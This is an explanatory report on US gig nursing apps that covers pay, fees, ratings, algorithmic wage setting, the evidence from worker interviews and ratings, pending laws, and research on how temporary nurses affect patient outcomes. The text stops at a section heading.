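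A hospital can cancel a shift after a nurse has won it. Dana, a 29-year-old nurse in St. Louis, arranges childcare and then wakes at five to find out whether the hospital has canceled. If it cancels more than two hours before the start, CareRev pays her nothing. If it cancels later, she sometimes gets two to four hours' pay. The hospital can also end a shift early and pay only for the hours worked. Hospitals cancel when they need fewer nurses than they expected, so Dana loses pay when their forecasts are wrong. If she cancels late, her attendance rating falls. Policies differ between companies, and even on one app only some shifts include cancellation pay.

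Nurses clock in by phone with location tracking switched on. A few interviewees lost pay because a weak signal kept them from logging in. Facilities that use Clipboard can follow a worker's location in real time before and during the shift.

In an appendix to the April 2026 report, Wells and Ustek Spilda list $7.97 in standard ShiftKey fees for each shift, up from about $6 in 2024. The fees cover accident insurance, malpractice insurance, and costs such as background checks. Instant payment to a debit card, which can arrive within minutes, costs another $2.99 or 2 percent of the shift's pay, whichever is more. A nursing assistant who works eight hours at $23.25 an hour earns $186. If she chooses instant payment, she pays $11.69 in fees and keeps $174.31, or $21.79 an hour before tax and travel.

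After a shift, the facility can review the nurse, and the platform updates her score. Clipboard Health starts workers at the maximum score of 100 points and deducts points for lateness or missed shifts, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. A low score restricts which shifts a worker can book. ShiftMed counts how many shifts a nurse completes and how early she cancels, and may mark her down for staying late. On ShiftKey, a nurse can withdraw a shift request without affecting her score if no facility has accepted it yet, according to ShiftKey's *Community Stories*.

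A worker can lose more than one shift because of her score. Kristin, who worked through Clipboard Health in Oregon, fell ill with severe pain while moving a patient and had to leave. Because she had walked out, the company refused to pay her for the hours she had worked. It also suspended her account for two weeks.

The platforms differ most in whom they employ and how a nurse gets a rate.

| Platform | Status of the nurses | How a nurse gets a shift and a rate |
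|---|---|---|
| CareRev | Contractors, though in California it has advertised since early 2025 that an outside firm will employ them | She requests a shift at a rate that software may have recommended |
| Clipboard Health | Contractors | She books at a posted rate or, on some shifts, bids |
| ShiftKey | Contractors | She bids and the facility accepts or declines |
| Nursa | Contractors | She picks up single shifts with no longer commitment |
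| ShiftMed | Employees | She picks from the open shifts in the app |

The entry for Nursa comes from its *FAQs for Nurses Interested in Picking Up PRN Shifts* ("PRN" means as needed). The California arrangement comes from Fairwork (2025), a rating of gig companies by an international research project based at Oxford and in Berlin.

### One night shift, priced several ways

Wells discussed unequal pay, personal data and bidding within two paragraphs of her testimony. An example with invented figures helps distinguish the three. A nursing home needs a nursing assistant for an eight-hour night shift. Four assistants are available, and the lowest hourly rates they would accept are $21, $23, $25 and $28.

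Suppose the home simply posts the shift at $26. Three of the four would take it, and whoever books first earns $208.

Now suppose the assistant who booked the shift cancels that afternoon, when most people have made other plans. The app reposts it as urgent at $34. This is pricing by demand: the rate goes up because few workers are available, and it is the same for anyone who books. Clipboard says it does this when a worker drops out.

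In a lowest-bid auction, the assistants start at $30 and undercut each other. Those who need $28, $25 and $23 drop out in turn. The last assistant wins at just under $23 and earns about $184, which is $24 less than at the posted rate. But her pay depends heavily on who else is bidding. If the assistants who needed $23 and $25 had been busy, she could have won at just under $28, and if nobody else had wanted the shift, she might have got $30. Bidding pushes pay down when several people want the same shift, but it can push pay up when a facility is desperate.

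When a platform sets pay from personal data, it can lower an assistant's pay without anyone bidding against her. The software has records of her past shifts and predicts that she will accept $21 an hour. It offers her that rate, and she accepts and earns $168 for the shift. It might have offered another assistant $25 an hour for the same shift. She has no way of knowing that the company would have paid more, whereas in the auction she at least knew that other people were bidding against her.

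Any of these methods can lead to different pay for the same shift. If the home books one assistant on Monday at $26 and another at $34 after a cancellation, their pay will differ even though no one used their personal data. The unequal pay that Wells described could therefore result from a personalized system or from ordinary changes in demand.

On ShiftKey, a facility can choose a nurse it knows over one who bids less, and the company tries to influence the bids. Wells and Ustek Spilda describe Aisha, a nursing assistant in Georgia, to whom ShiftKey recommends bids of $23.25 for some shifts and $25.58 for others. If she bids too high, the app labels her bid "Fair". If she bids too often, ShiftKey limits her haggling by telling her to accept the facility's default rate.

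ShiftKey reports that nurses who request shifts at least a week ahead have more than 90 percent of their bids accepted. If that figure is right, nurses who plan ahead seldom lose to a lower bid, which is some evidence against Wells's "race to the bottom". But the figure doesn't include the rates nurses bid, and their bids might be accepted so often because they have learned to ask for little. It also doesn't cover shifts requested at the last minute, when either nurses or facilities might be more desperate.

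### Algorithmic wage discrimination and surveillance wages

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, introduced the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" in a 2023 article in the *Columbia Law Review*. She defined it as paying individual workers different hourly rates for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and draw on detailed data about location, behavior, supply, demand and other factors. "Discrimination" is used as in "price discrimination", where a seller charges customers different prices. The practice doesn't require unequal treatment by race or sex, although a formula could produce it.

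Dubal based the article on years of fieldwork with ride-hailing drivers in California. She objected that such pay is both low and unpredictable. A driver can work as hard as the day before and earn less without learning why, and Dubal reported that drivers compared the work to gambling.

"Surveillance wages" is a narrower term for pay that a company sets using personal data it has collected about workers or bought from others. For instance, a company might infer from a payday loan that someone will accept a low rate. Wells treated the two terms as equivalent and described both as the use of nurses' personal data to determine wages. But Dubal's definition also covers formulas that respond to supply and demand, so a platform could meet it without knowing anything about a nurse's finances, which makes it easier to prove than the definition in Wells's testimony.

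Wells's wording has also become more cautious. In 2024 she and Ustek Spilda wrote that opaque, personalized pay structures "create" algorithmic wage discrimination. The April 2026 report says they "can create" it. In June she told Congress that they "could also enable" it, which is the wording that best fits the evidence.

### What researchers have documented in nursing

Workers' accounts, screenshots and ShiftKey's own advertising are good evidence that some platforms use bidding. Pricing by demand is also well documented, because companies sell it to hospitals as a feature. The evidence that nurses earn different amounts for the same shift comes from the interviews. Such differences are plausible given how bidding and urgent rates work, but nobody has published figures on how common or how large they are.

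Platforms also collect the kind of data needed to personalize pay, including which shifts a nurse has accepted, at what rates, how often she bids and where she is. Wells and Ustek Spilda suggested in 2024 that apps "may" use such information, and perhaps a nurse's credit card debt, to set her pay. They had no internal documents, pricing data or company statements showing that a nursing platform does so. Aisha doesn't know why she earns less than her peers on some shifts. This suggests that the pay is opaque, but it doesn't show what causes the difference.

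The argument for suspecting more comes from ride-hailing, where Dubal and others have studied pay for longer, and from how vendors describe their software. These are reasons to investigate, but not strong reasons to assume that nursing apps work the same way. An Uber driver gets a new offer every few minutes and has seconds to accept it, which produces a lot of data on what that driver will accept. A nurse might book three shifts a week, days ahead, at a rate that a facility's manager helped set. Vendors also have an incentive to exaggerate what their software can do.

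Researchers could test whether an app personalizes rates by adapting the method of Wells's Instacart study. They could ask nurses with the same license in one city to open the app at the same moment and record the rate for the same shift. If the rates differed, the app either personalized them or updated the rate before some nurses saw it. To find out whether personal data explained the differences, the researchers would need to compare nurses who differed in only one respect, such as whether they had accepted low rates in the past.

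ShiftKey's contract bans workers from using outside apps or data-scraping tools to study its app, which makes it harder to learn how the app works. Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose how their software works, but most platforms require workers to give up class actions, and CareRev and Clipboard Health require them to take disputes to private arbitration. Clipboard Health agreed in 2022 to pay $2.2 million to settle claims in California, but those claims were about unpaid overtime, not how the app set rates.

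### The 29 interviews

Most of what Wells told Congress about nurses' experience comes from interviews that she and Ustek Spilda's team conducted between November 2023 and September 2024. They spoke to 15 registered nurses and 14 nursing assistants in 16 states who worked through CareRev, Clipboard Health, ShiftKey or ShiftMed. All but two were women, and their average age was 33.

The team recruited people through LinkedIn and then asked participants to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. It avoided recruiting at health facilities so that nobody would feel pressured, and paid each participant a small amount. In video interviews lasting about an hour, researchers asked about people's work histories, their experiences on the apps and their feelings about gig work in general. They then removed names and sorted the transcripts by theme. They also read contracts, company filings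 and online forums.

Almost all of the 29 workers were frustrated that platforms didn't pay for canceled or shortened shifts. Several had received the cancellation as they pulled into the facility's parking lot. Fourteen said they couldn't make a living from the apps alone. Four earned little enough to qualify for public health insurance, and two had no insurance.

Yet 19 of the 29 planned to continue because they liked the job overall, and two said they would leave health care if they couldn't work this way. Many were looking after children, spouses or parents and valued being able to choose their hours. Wells and Ustek Spilda acknowledged that these findings complicated their account, but Wells left them out of her testimony to Congress.

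Interviews like these are good at uncovering problems a survey designer wouldn't have thought to ask about, such as losing pay to a weak phone signal, but they can't show how common those problems are. Snowball sampling tends to find people who know each other and may share the same complaints. Nursing assistants without a LinkedIn profile were less likely to hear of the study. Nineteen participants had used the apps for two years or more, so people who quickly gave up on them are probably underrepresented, which could make the group look more satisfied than gig nurses in general. The researchers wrote that they couldn't tell whether the group was representative, since nobody has reliable figures on the workforce's size or makeup.

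The study also had no comparison group. An employed nurse on an understaffed ward, or an agency nurse on a short contract, might have had many of the same complaints. The interviewees could describe what the apps showed them but not how the software had calculated a pay rate.

The records also contain small errors. The 2024 report describes Ashley as a 31-year-old in Pennsylvania, but its list of participants says she is 35 and from Indiana. The list also includes Leticia, a 31-year-old nursing assistant from Pennsylvania whom the researchers interviewed on the same day as Ashley, so someone probably mixed up the two pseudonyms. Kristin is a nursing assistant in the text and a nurse in the list, and her medical emergency is a hernia in one publication and appendicitis in another. Aisha's interview took place in March 2024, but the 2026 account of her shifts uses the higher fees that ShiftKey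 introduced later, so at least part of that account must come from another source. These discrepancies don't suggest that the researchers invented anyone, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on a single story such as Ashley's.

### What gig nurses earn

The platforms present bidding as a way for nurses to control their pay. ShiftKey invites nurses to bid "the hourly rate you feel you deserve". In a testimonial published by ShiftKey, a worker says she bids a little more when a facility is farther away, to cover gas, and that the facility can accept if the rate suits it. The company also promises that nurses can choose when, where and on which units they work, and be paid right after each shift. Companies choose their testimonials, but the interviews support the claim about flexibility.

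The study's pay figures also support the claim that gig rates are often higher. Nursing assistants reported an average of $22 an hour, about 20 percent more than the $18.33 that employed assistants earn nationally. Nurses reported $59, about 30 percent more than the national $45.42. In the 48-hour example, a contractor needed a rate about 17 percent higher than an employee's to make up for lost overtime and extra payroll tax. Both groups' higher rates would cover that, but an assistant would have almost nothing left for fees, uniforms, insurance or canceled shifts. The comparison is rough because it compares national figures with what 29 volunteers recalled earning, and the volunteers included ShiftMed's employees.

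Ashley earned an average of $23 an hour on ShiftKey, but Wells and Ustek Spilda put her take-home pay at roughly $13. On an eight-hour shift, the $6 fee and payroll tax together would leave her about $19 an hour. The remaining $6-an-hour difference would have to come from things like travel, equipment, income tax and the unpaid time she spends bidding, but the report doesn't itemize them. Bidding and travel do reduce what she earns per hour, but an employed assistant also drives to work and pays income tax, so the $13 figure shouldn't be compared with an employee's wage before tax.

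Clipboard advertises average pay of $32 an hour. That average combines nursing assistants with nurses, who earn far more, so it doesn't show what either group typically earns. If Clipboard paid the rates reported in the interviews, the average would be $32 if nursing assistants worked about three-quarters of the hours. The figure also leaves out workers' costs. The platforms have the data to calculate a more useful figure, the median pay for each occupation and state after fees, with canceled shifts included.

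### The Fairwork ratings

Fairwork's March 2025 ratings covered 11 American platforms, including the nursing platforms CareRev, Clipboard Health, ShiftKey and ShiftMed. Fairwork rates companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each area is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only if it has earned the first. ShiftMed scored two out of ten. The other three nursing platforms scored zero, as did Uber, Lyft and DoorDash.

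Fairwork awards a point only when it has enough evidence that a company meets a standard, and it says a missing point doesn't necessarily mean the company breaks the standard. Researchers asked the companies for evidence and relied on public documents and interviews when managers declined to take part. A score of zero can therefore reflect bad conditions, a lack of cooperation or both. Companies in other countries have scored as high as eight, which Fairwork takes as proof that its standards are realistic. Some of them may have scored higher partly because national law there already gives platform workers more protection.

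Fairwork gave ShiftMed one point for clear contract terms and one for pay. Spilda, Graham and Wells (2025), in *New report reveals best and worst practices in the platform economy*, wrote that only ShiftMed could ensure the minimum wage after costs, as the standard requires. The full report claims only that ShiftMed's gross pay reaches the minimum wage. Fairwork's reason, given on its page about ShiftMed, is that the company's workers are employees, so the law guarantees them that wage. The difference between gross pay and pay after costs hardly matters here for nurses who earn several times the minimum, but Fairwork awarded the point more for their legal status than for anything it measured about their pay.

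The ratings also don't independently confirm the interviews. Wells was the principal investigator for both, Dubal co-wrote the report, and Aisha, Crystal and Kristin appear in both publications. Fairwork interviewed 79 workers, but many drove for Uber or delivered food. The ratings use evidence from January to August 2024 and were valid only until October 2025, so they describe the platforms as they were well before the hearing.

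### Whether employee status would make pay clearer

ShiftMed already employs its nurses, so it is the best test of whether reclassifying nurses as employees would fix opaque pay. Crystal, who used ShiftMed in New York while working full-time in a hair salon, liked the wages and preferred the app to Clipboard Health because ShiftMed had a phone number she could call in an emergency.

ShiftMed scores its nurses and gives those with higher scores earlier access to shifts. Workers suspect that a low score also brings lower pay offers, though nobody has shown this. Crystal said her wages had fallen over the previous year. ShiftMed also advertises, much as its competitors do, that its software can help hospitals "intelligently route labor needs to the lowest-cost workforce". Wells and Ustek Spilda concluded from interviews with ShiftMed workers that significant problems remain even when a company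 classifies its nurses correctly.

Hospitals use similar tools for their own staff. A director at Mercy, the hospital system with its own scheduling app, described using AI and "dynamic pricing" to offer the most money where the need is greatest. Another administrator told a research firm that without such a tool, the hospital would probably have raised pay for everyone who picked up an extra shift. The hospital saves money by paying more only for hard-to-fill shifts. Nurses can reasonably dislike that, but paying more for unpopular night shifts is an old and widely accepted practice. The practice is harder to defend when nurses can't find out what the rate depends on.

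Employment law generally lets an employer pay two people differently above the minimum wage, unless the reason is one the law forbids, such as race or sex. An employer could even let its nurses bid against each other, as long as the winning rate stayed above the minimum. Employee status would still let nurses compare their pay without risking punishment, and they could bring claims under discrimination laws that mostly don't cover contractors. They could more easily discover that the app paid them differently, but the company still wouldn't have to explain how it set the rates.

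Under CareRev's arrangement in California, an outside firm would be the nurse's legal employer, while CareRev's app would continue to offer the shifts. The nurse could gain an employee's rights without learning any more about how the software sets her pay rate.

Pay rules could address this directly, whoever employs the nurse, by requiring platforms to show every qualified nurse the same rate for a shift, disclose what the facility pays and list the data used to set the price. Under a similar Fairwork standard, workers on platforms that use dynamic pricing should be able to see the data and calculations behind their pay. ShiftMed didn't earn the point that includes this requirement, but the point has other conditions, and Fairwork doesn't specify which of them ShiftMed missed. Companies would probably object that publishing a formula gives away a trade secret and helps people game it. That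 objection is weaker against showing everyone the same rate, which reveals nothing about the formula.

### Laws on pay set by algorithm

Lawmakers have so far focused more on algorithms that set consumer prices than on those that set wages. Since November 2025, New York has required businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but the law doesn't apply to wages.

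A different New York law does concern nurses' pay. In 2025 the state began treating gig nursing platforms as staffing agencies and requiring them to report wages every quarter, according to *Nurses Sound Alarm as 'Uber for Nursing' Apps Push to Deregulate Healthcare*. According to Wells, such reports in other states give the average wage and the average charge to facilities for each type of worker. Averages like these would help answer the nurses' question about how much the platform keeps, but they wouldn't show whether two nurses earned different amounts on the same night.

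Bills that regulate how pay is set have had less success. In February 2025 AI Now and other groups proposed state laws against surveillance prices and wages. Colorado legislators considered a bill that year, HB25-1264, to ban using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages, but did not pass it that session. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, which would have required employers to notify workers when they used automated systems for decisions about matters such as pay and discipline.

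Representatives Greg Casar and Rashida Tlaib introduced the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act in July 2025. It would prohibit companies from using surveillance data to set individual wages or prices. Such a ban would cover the $21 offer in the invented example, if anyone could prove how the software set it, but probably not the auction or the $34 urgent rate. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

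## What temporary staffing does to patient care

Wells reasoned that patients get worse care when nurses don't know the ward, have little supervision, change from day to day or come to work ill. Her interviews are evidence of these conditions, but measuring their effect on patients requires counting falls, infections and deaths. Researchers have counted these for temporary staff in general, but not for gig nurses.

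### Arriving on an unfamiliar ward

Most facilities don't require an orientation for gig nurses, according to Wells and Ustek Spilda. Interviewees described searching for supply closets, being unable to get into patient records and not knowing whom to ask for help. Some couldn't find out what medication a patient was on or whether a patient needed help eating. A nursing assistant who doesn't know that a resident has trouble swallowing could give him food he chokes on.

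Almost every interviewee complained about a lack of supervision. Crystal, who worked through ShiftMed, seldom had a manager in the building. She often looked after 30 nursing home residents at once, and she brought her own thermometer and blood pressure cuff because some facilities had none. Aisha said she had nobody to complain to if she saw someone mistreat a patient. Another worker said she had to be careful not to let her standards slip. Others described unlocked medication and facilities that did nothing about workers who turned up on drugs.

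Shakayla, a nurse in Los Angeles, took ShiftMed shifts on top of her regular job as a travel nurse for a staffing agency. On the ShiftMed shifts she found broken machines and missing equipment, and sometimes she couldn't open patient records. She said hospitals with more money were "like night and day" by comparison. Her account suggests that the facility explains at least part of the difference between the two kinds of temporary work. A nursing home that can't keep its staff may use apps more than others and also give worse care, whoever is on shift. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the staffing from the effect of the facility, and most of the statistical studies have the same problem.

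In an appendix to their April 2026 report, Wells and Ustek Spilda cite an inspection of a Nebraska nursing home after a resident died there. Inspectors found that staff working through ShiftKey had not carried out a CPR checklist properly, and that ShiftKey gave no training in the home's procedures. These findings don't prove that an orientation would have saved the resident. Federal rules require nursing homes to train contract workers as well as their own employees, so the home shared the responsibility. ShiftKey advises workers to arrive early to find the supplies and meet the nurse on duty, but nobody pays them for that time.

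Omar referred to data when she claimed that temporary nurses get the most difficult units, but her published remarks name no source. Dana, the nurse in St. Louis, said that a hospital had given her its worst patients because she was a gig nurse, and that she left in tears. But *Nurse staffing models that rely on employment of temporary nurses* (Wolbers, van Oostveen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 49 studies, describes research in intensive care where agency nurses often got the less seriously ill patients and some worried about losing their skills. How a ward treats temporary nurses probably depends on whether its permanent staff resent them or doubt their abilities.

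### Working while ill

Wells told Congress that "some gig nurses" had reported coming to work sick, and she linked this to the lack of paid sick days. The 2024 report describes how Kristin, the nursing assistant in Oregon, tested positive for COVID-19 and couldn't work out how to cancel her shift on Clipboard Health without losing attendance points. She asked the facility to cancel instead, but it refused, so she went to work.

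Kristin would also have lost a day's pay by staying home, but in the published account the attendance points and the facility's refusal led her to go in, so paid sick leave might not have changed her decision. ShiftMed, which employs its nurses, also lowers their scores for late cancellations, so an employee with sick leave could have the same reason to work while infected. A rule against penalizing workers who cancel because of illness would address the problem more directly.

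A single case can't show how often gig nurses work while ill, or whether they do it more than permanent staff, who sometimes do it too. But nursing home residents are mostly old and frail, and a sick assistant who washes and feeds 30 of them could infect many in one night.

### Lien's study of a nursing home

To support her claim that gig nursing can hurt care throughout a facility, Wells cited a 2023 article by Chia Yu Lien in *Sociology of Health & Illness*. Lien conducted an ethnography, a study based on long-term observation, at a 90-bed nursing home in the Midwest from June 2020 to May 2021. Bayuo, Baffour and colleagues (2026), in *Gigification of Nursing Services*, summarize the study's three main findings: the apps paid gig nurses well but deepened the home's budget deficit, gave the nurses more autonomy but left a gap in managers' oversight, and divided the work unevenly, which demoralized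 the permanent staff.

Wells and Ustek Spilda explain how these problems made each other worse. Gig nurses cost more than employees, so the home took in more residents to cover the expense. The employees then had more people to look after, and they also worked weekends and holidays and did extra tasks without pay. Care could therefore get worse even if every gig nurse was competent, because using them added to the permanent staff's workload. Comparing individual gig nurses with individual employees would miss this effect.

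The study covers one home during the first year of the pandemic, when staffing was unusually difficult, so it can't show how common the pattern is. Wells and Ustek Spilda also credit Lien with finding that gig nursing led to more medical errors and catheter use, but observing a single home can't establish that. The claim probably comes from earlier statistical research on agency staff, some of which linked agency nursing assistants to catheter use.

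### Hospital patients

In the most informative hospital study, *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (2024), Griffiths, Saville and colleagues linked staff rosters from 185 wards in England to the records of 626,313 admissions between 2015 and 2020. For each of a patient's first five days in the hospital, they recorded whether the ward had fewer nursing hours than usual and how many of those hours temporary staff had worked. They estimated how both affected the risk of dying within 30 days, allowing for the patient's age, diagnosis and other illnesses.

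The model also allowed for lasting differences between wards. Otherwise, a badly run ward that had more deaths and also relied more on temporary staff could make temporary staff look dangerous even if they were not.

The risk of death rose by 2.3 percent for each additional 10 percent of registered nurses' hours worked by temporary nurses. This increase did not depend on whether the nurses came from an outside agency or from the hospital's own "bank", a pool of temporary staff it employs directly. But for nursing assistants, the increase was about 2 percent when they came from the bank and 4 percent when they came from an agency.

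American evidence is weaker but more recent. *Association of Travel Nursing With Quality Outcomes in Hospitalized Patients* (2026), which came out two days after the hearing, covers a 630-bed hospital in Camden, New Jersey. Agency nurses worked 0.9 percent of its shifts in 2019 and 12.7 percent in 2023. In months when their share exceeded 10 percent, the hospital averaged 10.1 safety events, such as pressure ulcers and surgical complications, compared with 7.0 in months when it was below 5 percent. After the researchers adjusted for how full the hospital was and how ill its patients were, agency staffing was still associated with safety events but no longer with infections.

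The researchers acknowledge that the pandemic could still explain part of the increase. Travel nurses also typically stay for 13 weeks, long enough to learn where everything is. The article cites a larger 2025 study by Patricia Pittman and colleagues, which linked heavy use of agency nurses to more pressure ulcers and bleeding around the time of surgery.

Other studies conflict with these findings. In the review by Wolbers and colleagues, one group of researchers found higher death rates in hospitals with more agency nurses, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for how good each hospital was as a place to work. Another group found more falls on units where temporary nurses worked at least 15 percent of the hours, but fewer medication errors where they worked 5 to 15 percent. The temporary nurses may have been more careful because they knew they were unfamiliar with the system.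 On a rehabilitation unit, adding an agency worker was associated with a 5.8 percent lower probability of a safety incident.

Wolbers and colleagues concluded that heavy use of unfamiliar temporary nurses is most likely to cause harm on wards already short of staff. Where permanent staff have time to explain how things work, an experienced temporary nurse can do well and even teach them something. This partly supports Wells, since many of her interviewees described understaffed wards.

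### Nursing home residents

Nursing homes matter more for Wells's argument, because many gig shifts are there and half of her interviewees were nursing assistants. *The Increase in Contract CNA Staffing in U.S. Nursing Homes* (Stepick, Hailer and colleagues, 2024) covers certified nursing assistants (CNAs) who worked in a home without being its employees. Their share of all CNA hours rose from 2 percent in 2017 to 11 percent in 2022. Homes that used more of them had lower ratings on the federal five-star scale. Residents of those homes had more urinary infections, pressure ulcers and long-term catheters, and fewer short-stay residents regained the ability to do things for themselves.

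Two other analyses also link temporary nurses to lower ratings, but their estimates differ. Davlyatov, Weech-Maldonado and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Impact of Contract Nurse Utilization on Nursing Home Quality* that a 10 percent increase in the contract share was associated with 10 percent lower odds of a higher rating. Becker's Hospital Review's *Agency nurses linked to lower CMS ratings* describes research that put the reduction at 4 to 5 percent.

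*Falls in the Nursing Home* (Khoja, MacLean and colleagues, 2026), however, found almost no connection between agency staff and falls that caused injury in 11,183 homes with 1.1 million long-stay residents in the second half of 2019. The exception was well-staffed homes that used a small number of agency registered nurses, where the rate was 15 percent higher. If agency nurses were causing the falls, the rate should also have been higher in homes that used more of them, but it was not, so this exception may be due to chance.

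The same study gives a reason for caution when comparing homes. Among poorly staffed homes, those with more nursing assistant hours had more injuries. Extra assistants are unlikely to cause falls. More likely, homes with frailer residents hired more assistants, and the study didn't fully adjust for the difference. Homes that rely on agency workers may also differ in ways that no database records.

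The case against temporary staff is stronger for nursing assistants than for registered nurses. In the review by Wolbers and colleagues, one nursing home study linked extra agency registered nurses to better care. Another linked agency assistants to more pressure ulcers, more use of restraints and worse pain control. Agency assistants also had the worst results in England. One possible reason is that registered nurses have much the same training everywhere, while an assistant's work depends on knowing details about the residents, such as who needs turning at night and who won't ask for water.

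### Gig nurses in the statistics

None of these outcome studies separates gig nursing platforms from ordinary agencies. American nursing homes report their staff's hours to the federal government, but the data distinguish only between a home's own employees and everyone else. Stepick and colleagues point out that the second group includes both people hired by the hour or shift and travel staff who stay for months, so a ShiftKey contractor on her first night would count the same as an agency assistant in her tenth week.

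Bayuo and colleagues found only 16 sources on gig and similar temporary nursing in the United States, Britain and Canada, and called the literature "extremely scanty". One was a large study linking contract nurses to more violations in nursing homes, but its data end in 2002, long before the apps existed. In the appendix to the 2026 report, Wells and Ustek Spilda describe the effect of algorithmic management and AI scheduling on health care as "largely unknown". Wells did not include that caveat in her testimony to Congress seven weeks later.

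Gig nurses might do worse than the average agency worker because many of their bookings last only one shift, which gives them less time to learn. But some return to the same places, for instance where a facility has marked them as favorites. *Work Schedule Preferences and Shift Schedules of Per‐Diem Nurses*, a study of Swiss platform data, also found that nurses worked for fewer than ten institutions each. A gig nurse on her twentieth shift at a nursing home may know its residents better than an employee who started last week.

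The platforms could help settle the question because they have records of who worked where and how often each worker had been there before. Researchers could combine these records with data on falls and infections, then compare first-time gig workers, returning gig workers and agency staff at the same facility.

### Temporary doctors

Begay told the subcommittee that locum tenens work doesn't compromise the quality of care. Her main evidence was a 2017 study in *JAMA* by Daniel Blumenthal and colleagues, who examined more than 1.8 million hospitalizations of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. They found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days between patients treated by locum internal medicine doctors and those treated by other doctors. A large difference would almost certainly have shown up in so many cases.

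She also cited a 2021 study from an 800-bed hospital in Toledo, Ohio. Patients of temporary (locum) hospitalists, doctors who care only for people staying in the hospital, went home sooner and cost less to treat. They were no more likely to die or return to the hospital. These results are encouraging, but they come from one hospital and may partly reflect how it divided patients among its teams.

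Begay concluded that locum tenens clinicians expand access "without sacrificing patient outcomes", which goes further than her evidence. The only outcome she reported from the *JAMA* study was death, which leaves out pressure ulcers and drug errors that don't kill the patient within a month. Both studies were about hospital doctors, so they don't measure the care given by locum surgeons, or by the nurse practitioners and nurse anesthetists whom Begay also had in mind.

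Research on continuity gives some support to her view. *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Farid, Tsugawa and Jena, 2021) found no overall increase in deaths when one hospital doctor handed patients over to another. Among the sickest quarter of patients, those more likely to have a handoff died more often, though the researchers called this analysis exploratory.

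We can't learn much about gig nurses from these findings because the jobs are so different. A locum doctor may follow the same patients for a week or more, and the permanent nurses on the ward can tell her what happened overnight. A gig assistant may be there for only eight hours, mostly without seeing a permanent colleague. Her mistakes, such as leaving someone in one position for too long, are also hard to detect from death rates. For the same reasons, poor results for agency assistants in nursing homes are not evidence against locum doctors.

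### When the alternative is an empty shift

The comparison so far has been between temporary and permanent staff, but when an assistant calls in sick shortly before a shift, the manager may have to choose between a temporary worker and nobody. *Agency Staff Utilization in Nursing Homes and Assisted Livings* (Mese, Berner and Bowblis, 2025), a survey of facilities in Ohio, found that 78 percent of the nursing homes that used agency aides used them to cover last-minute absences, and 77 percent used them for weekends and nights that were hard to fill.

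Leaving such shifts empty is dangerous. Griffiths and colleagues found that each day a ward had fewer registered nurses than usual raised a patient's risk of death by 7.9 percent. A shortage of assistants raised it by about as much. In American nursing homes, *Association of Staffing Instability With Quality of Nursing Home Care* linked frequent days of below-average staffing to worse care. The link appeared in 9 of 12 measures for nursing assistants, in 10 of 12 for licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, and in none for registered nurses.

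Griffiths and colleagues also estimated that filling a nursing shortage with permanent nurses reduces the risk of death by 7.7 percent, while using temporary nurses reduces it by 4.1 percent. If 55 out of 1,000 patients would die after a day on a short-staffed ward, which is close to the average in the study, permanent nurses would reduce that to about 51 and temporary nurses to about 53. If the ward lacked assistants and got them from an agency, deaths would fall by only 1.2 percent, or less than one death per 1,000 patients.

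These estimates assume that staffing caused the differences in deaths, which an observational study can't prove. They also come from English hospitals, not American nursing homes. Still, they are the best available evidence on this objection, and they support it for registered nurses. On a given night, a temporary nurse is better than no nurse, though not as good as a permanent one. For agency assistants, the benefit in lives saved is close to zero, but they may still help in ways the study didn't measure, such as by taking residents to the toilet at night.

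Over a year, a facility has more options. Wells and Ustek Spilda argue that the United States has enough nurses but too few decent nursing jobs. More than 5 million people are licensed as registered nurses, and about 3.3 million work as registered nurses. Better pay and staffing might bring some of the others back, but many have probably retired or changed careers, and none can help a manager who needs someone tonight. If the apps disappeared, the two interviewees who would leave health care would also add to the staffing gaps.

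Many facilities use temporary staff for more than emergencies. More than 55 percent of the Ohio homes that used agency aides had used them to fill in for an employee for over four weeks, and the Swiss study found that institutions mostly booked platform nurses well in advance. A home that knows a month ahead that it will need someone has time to recruit an employee.

Relying on temporary workers can also make recruiting harder. They cost homes up to 60 percent more than employees, according to Fierce Healthcare. *Agency Nursing Staff Utilization and Turnover in Nursing Homes* found that homes with more agency staff lost more of their own employees, particularly registered nurses. This may be partly because homes that lose nurses need replacements, but Lien's account of tired, resentful employees shows how temporary staff could also drive permanent ones away. Even if a facility is right to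 fill each empty shift, care can still get worse if the cost keeps it from hiring permanent staff for those shifts.

### Contractor status, the app and the facility

Most of the problems the interviewees described would remain if the platforms employed their nurses. ShiftMed does employ its nurses, and Crystal and Shakayla both worked for it. A nursing assistant who also worked there had just finished a 16-hour double shift when her supervisor told her to stay another four hours because nobody had come to relieve her. When she called ShiftMed, it told her that the facility could require this, though working 20 hours straight endangers patients whether or not the worker earns overtime.

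The table lists the most likely cause of each problem and a change that would address it.

| Problem | Most likely cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse can't find supplies or open records | She is new to the facility | A short paid orientation and working logins |
| Patients keep seeing new people | Facilities book single shifts | Repeat bookings or permanent staff |
| She works while ill | The app's attendance score, and no sick pay if she is a contractor | Cancellation without penalty, and paid sick leave |
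| She can't reach anyone in an emergency | The app offers a chatbot instead of a phone number | A staffed phone line and a named supervisor on site |
| She has 30 residents to look after | The facility has too few staff | Higher staffing levels |
| The platform doesn't know that she has lost her license | It relies on her to report it | Regular checks with state licensing boards |

Contractor status directly causes only the missing sick pay. It may contribute to the other problems, since a company has less reason to train people it doesn't employ and may fear that training them would make it look like their employer. The license problem is specific to the platforms. ShiftKey's contract makes workers responsible for telling the company about disciplinary action against them, and Bayuo and colleagues report that many platforms have no standard way to verify credentials.

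Some contracts between platforms and facilities also make continuity of care harder by preventing facilities from hiring gig nurses who already know the patients and are willing to stay. Crystal wanted to apply for a permanent job at a nursing home she thought was better run than the others, but its contract with ShiftMed prevented it from hiring her. Gig nurses in Wisconsin reported the same problem with CareRev.

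## State bills that set gig nursing platforms apart from staffing agencies

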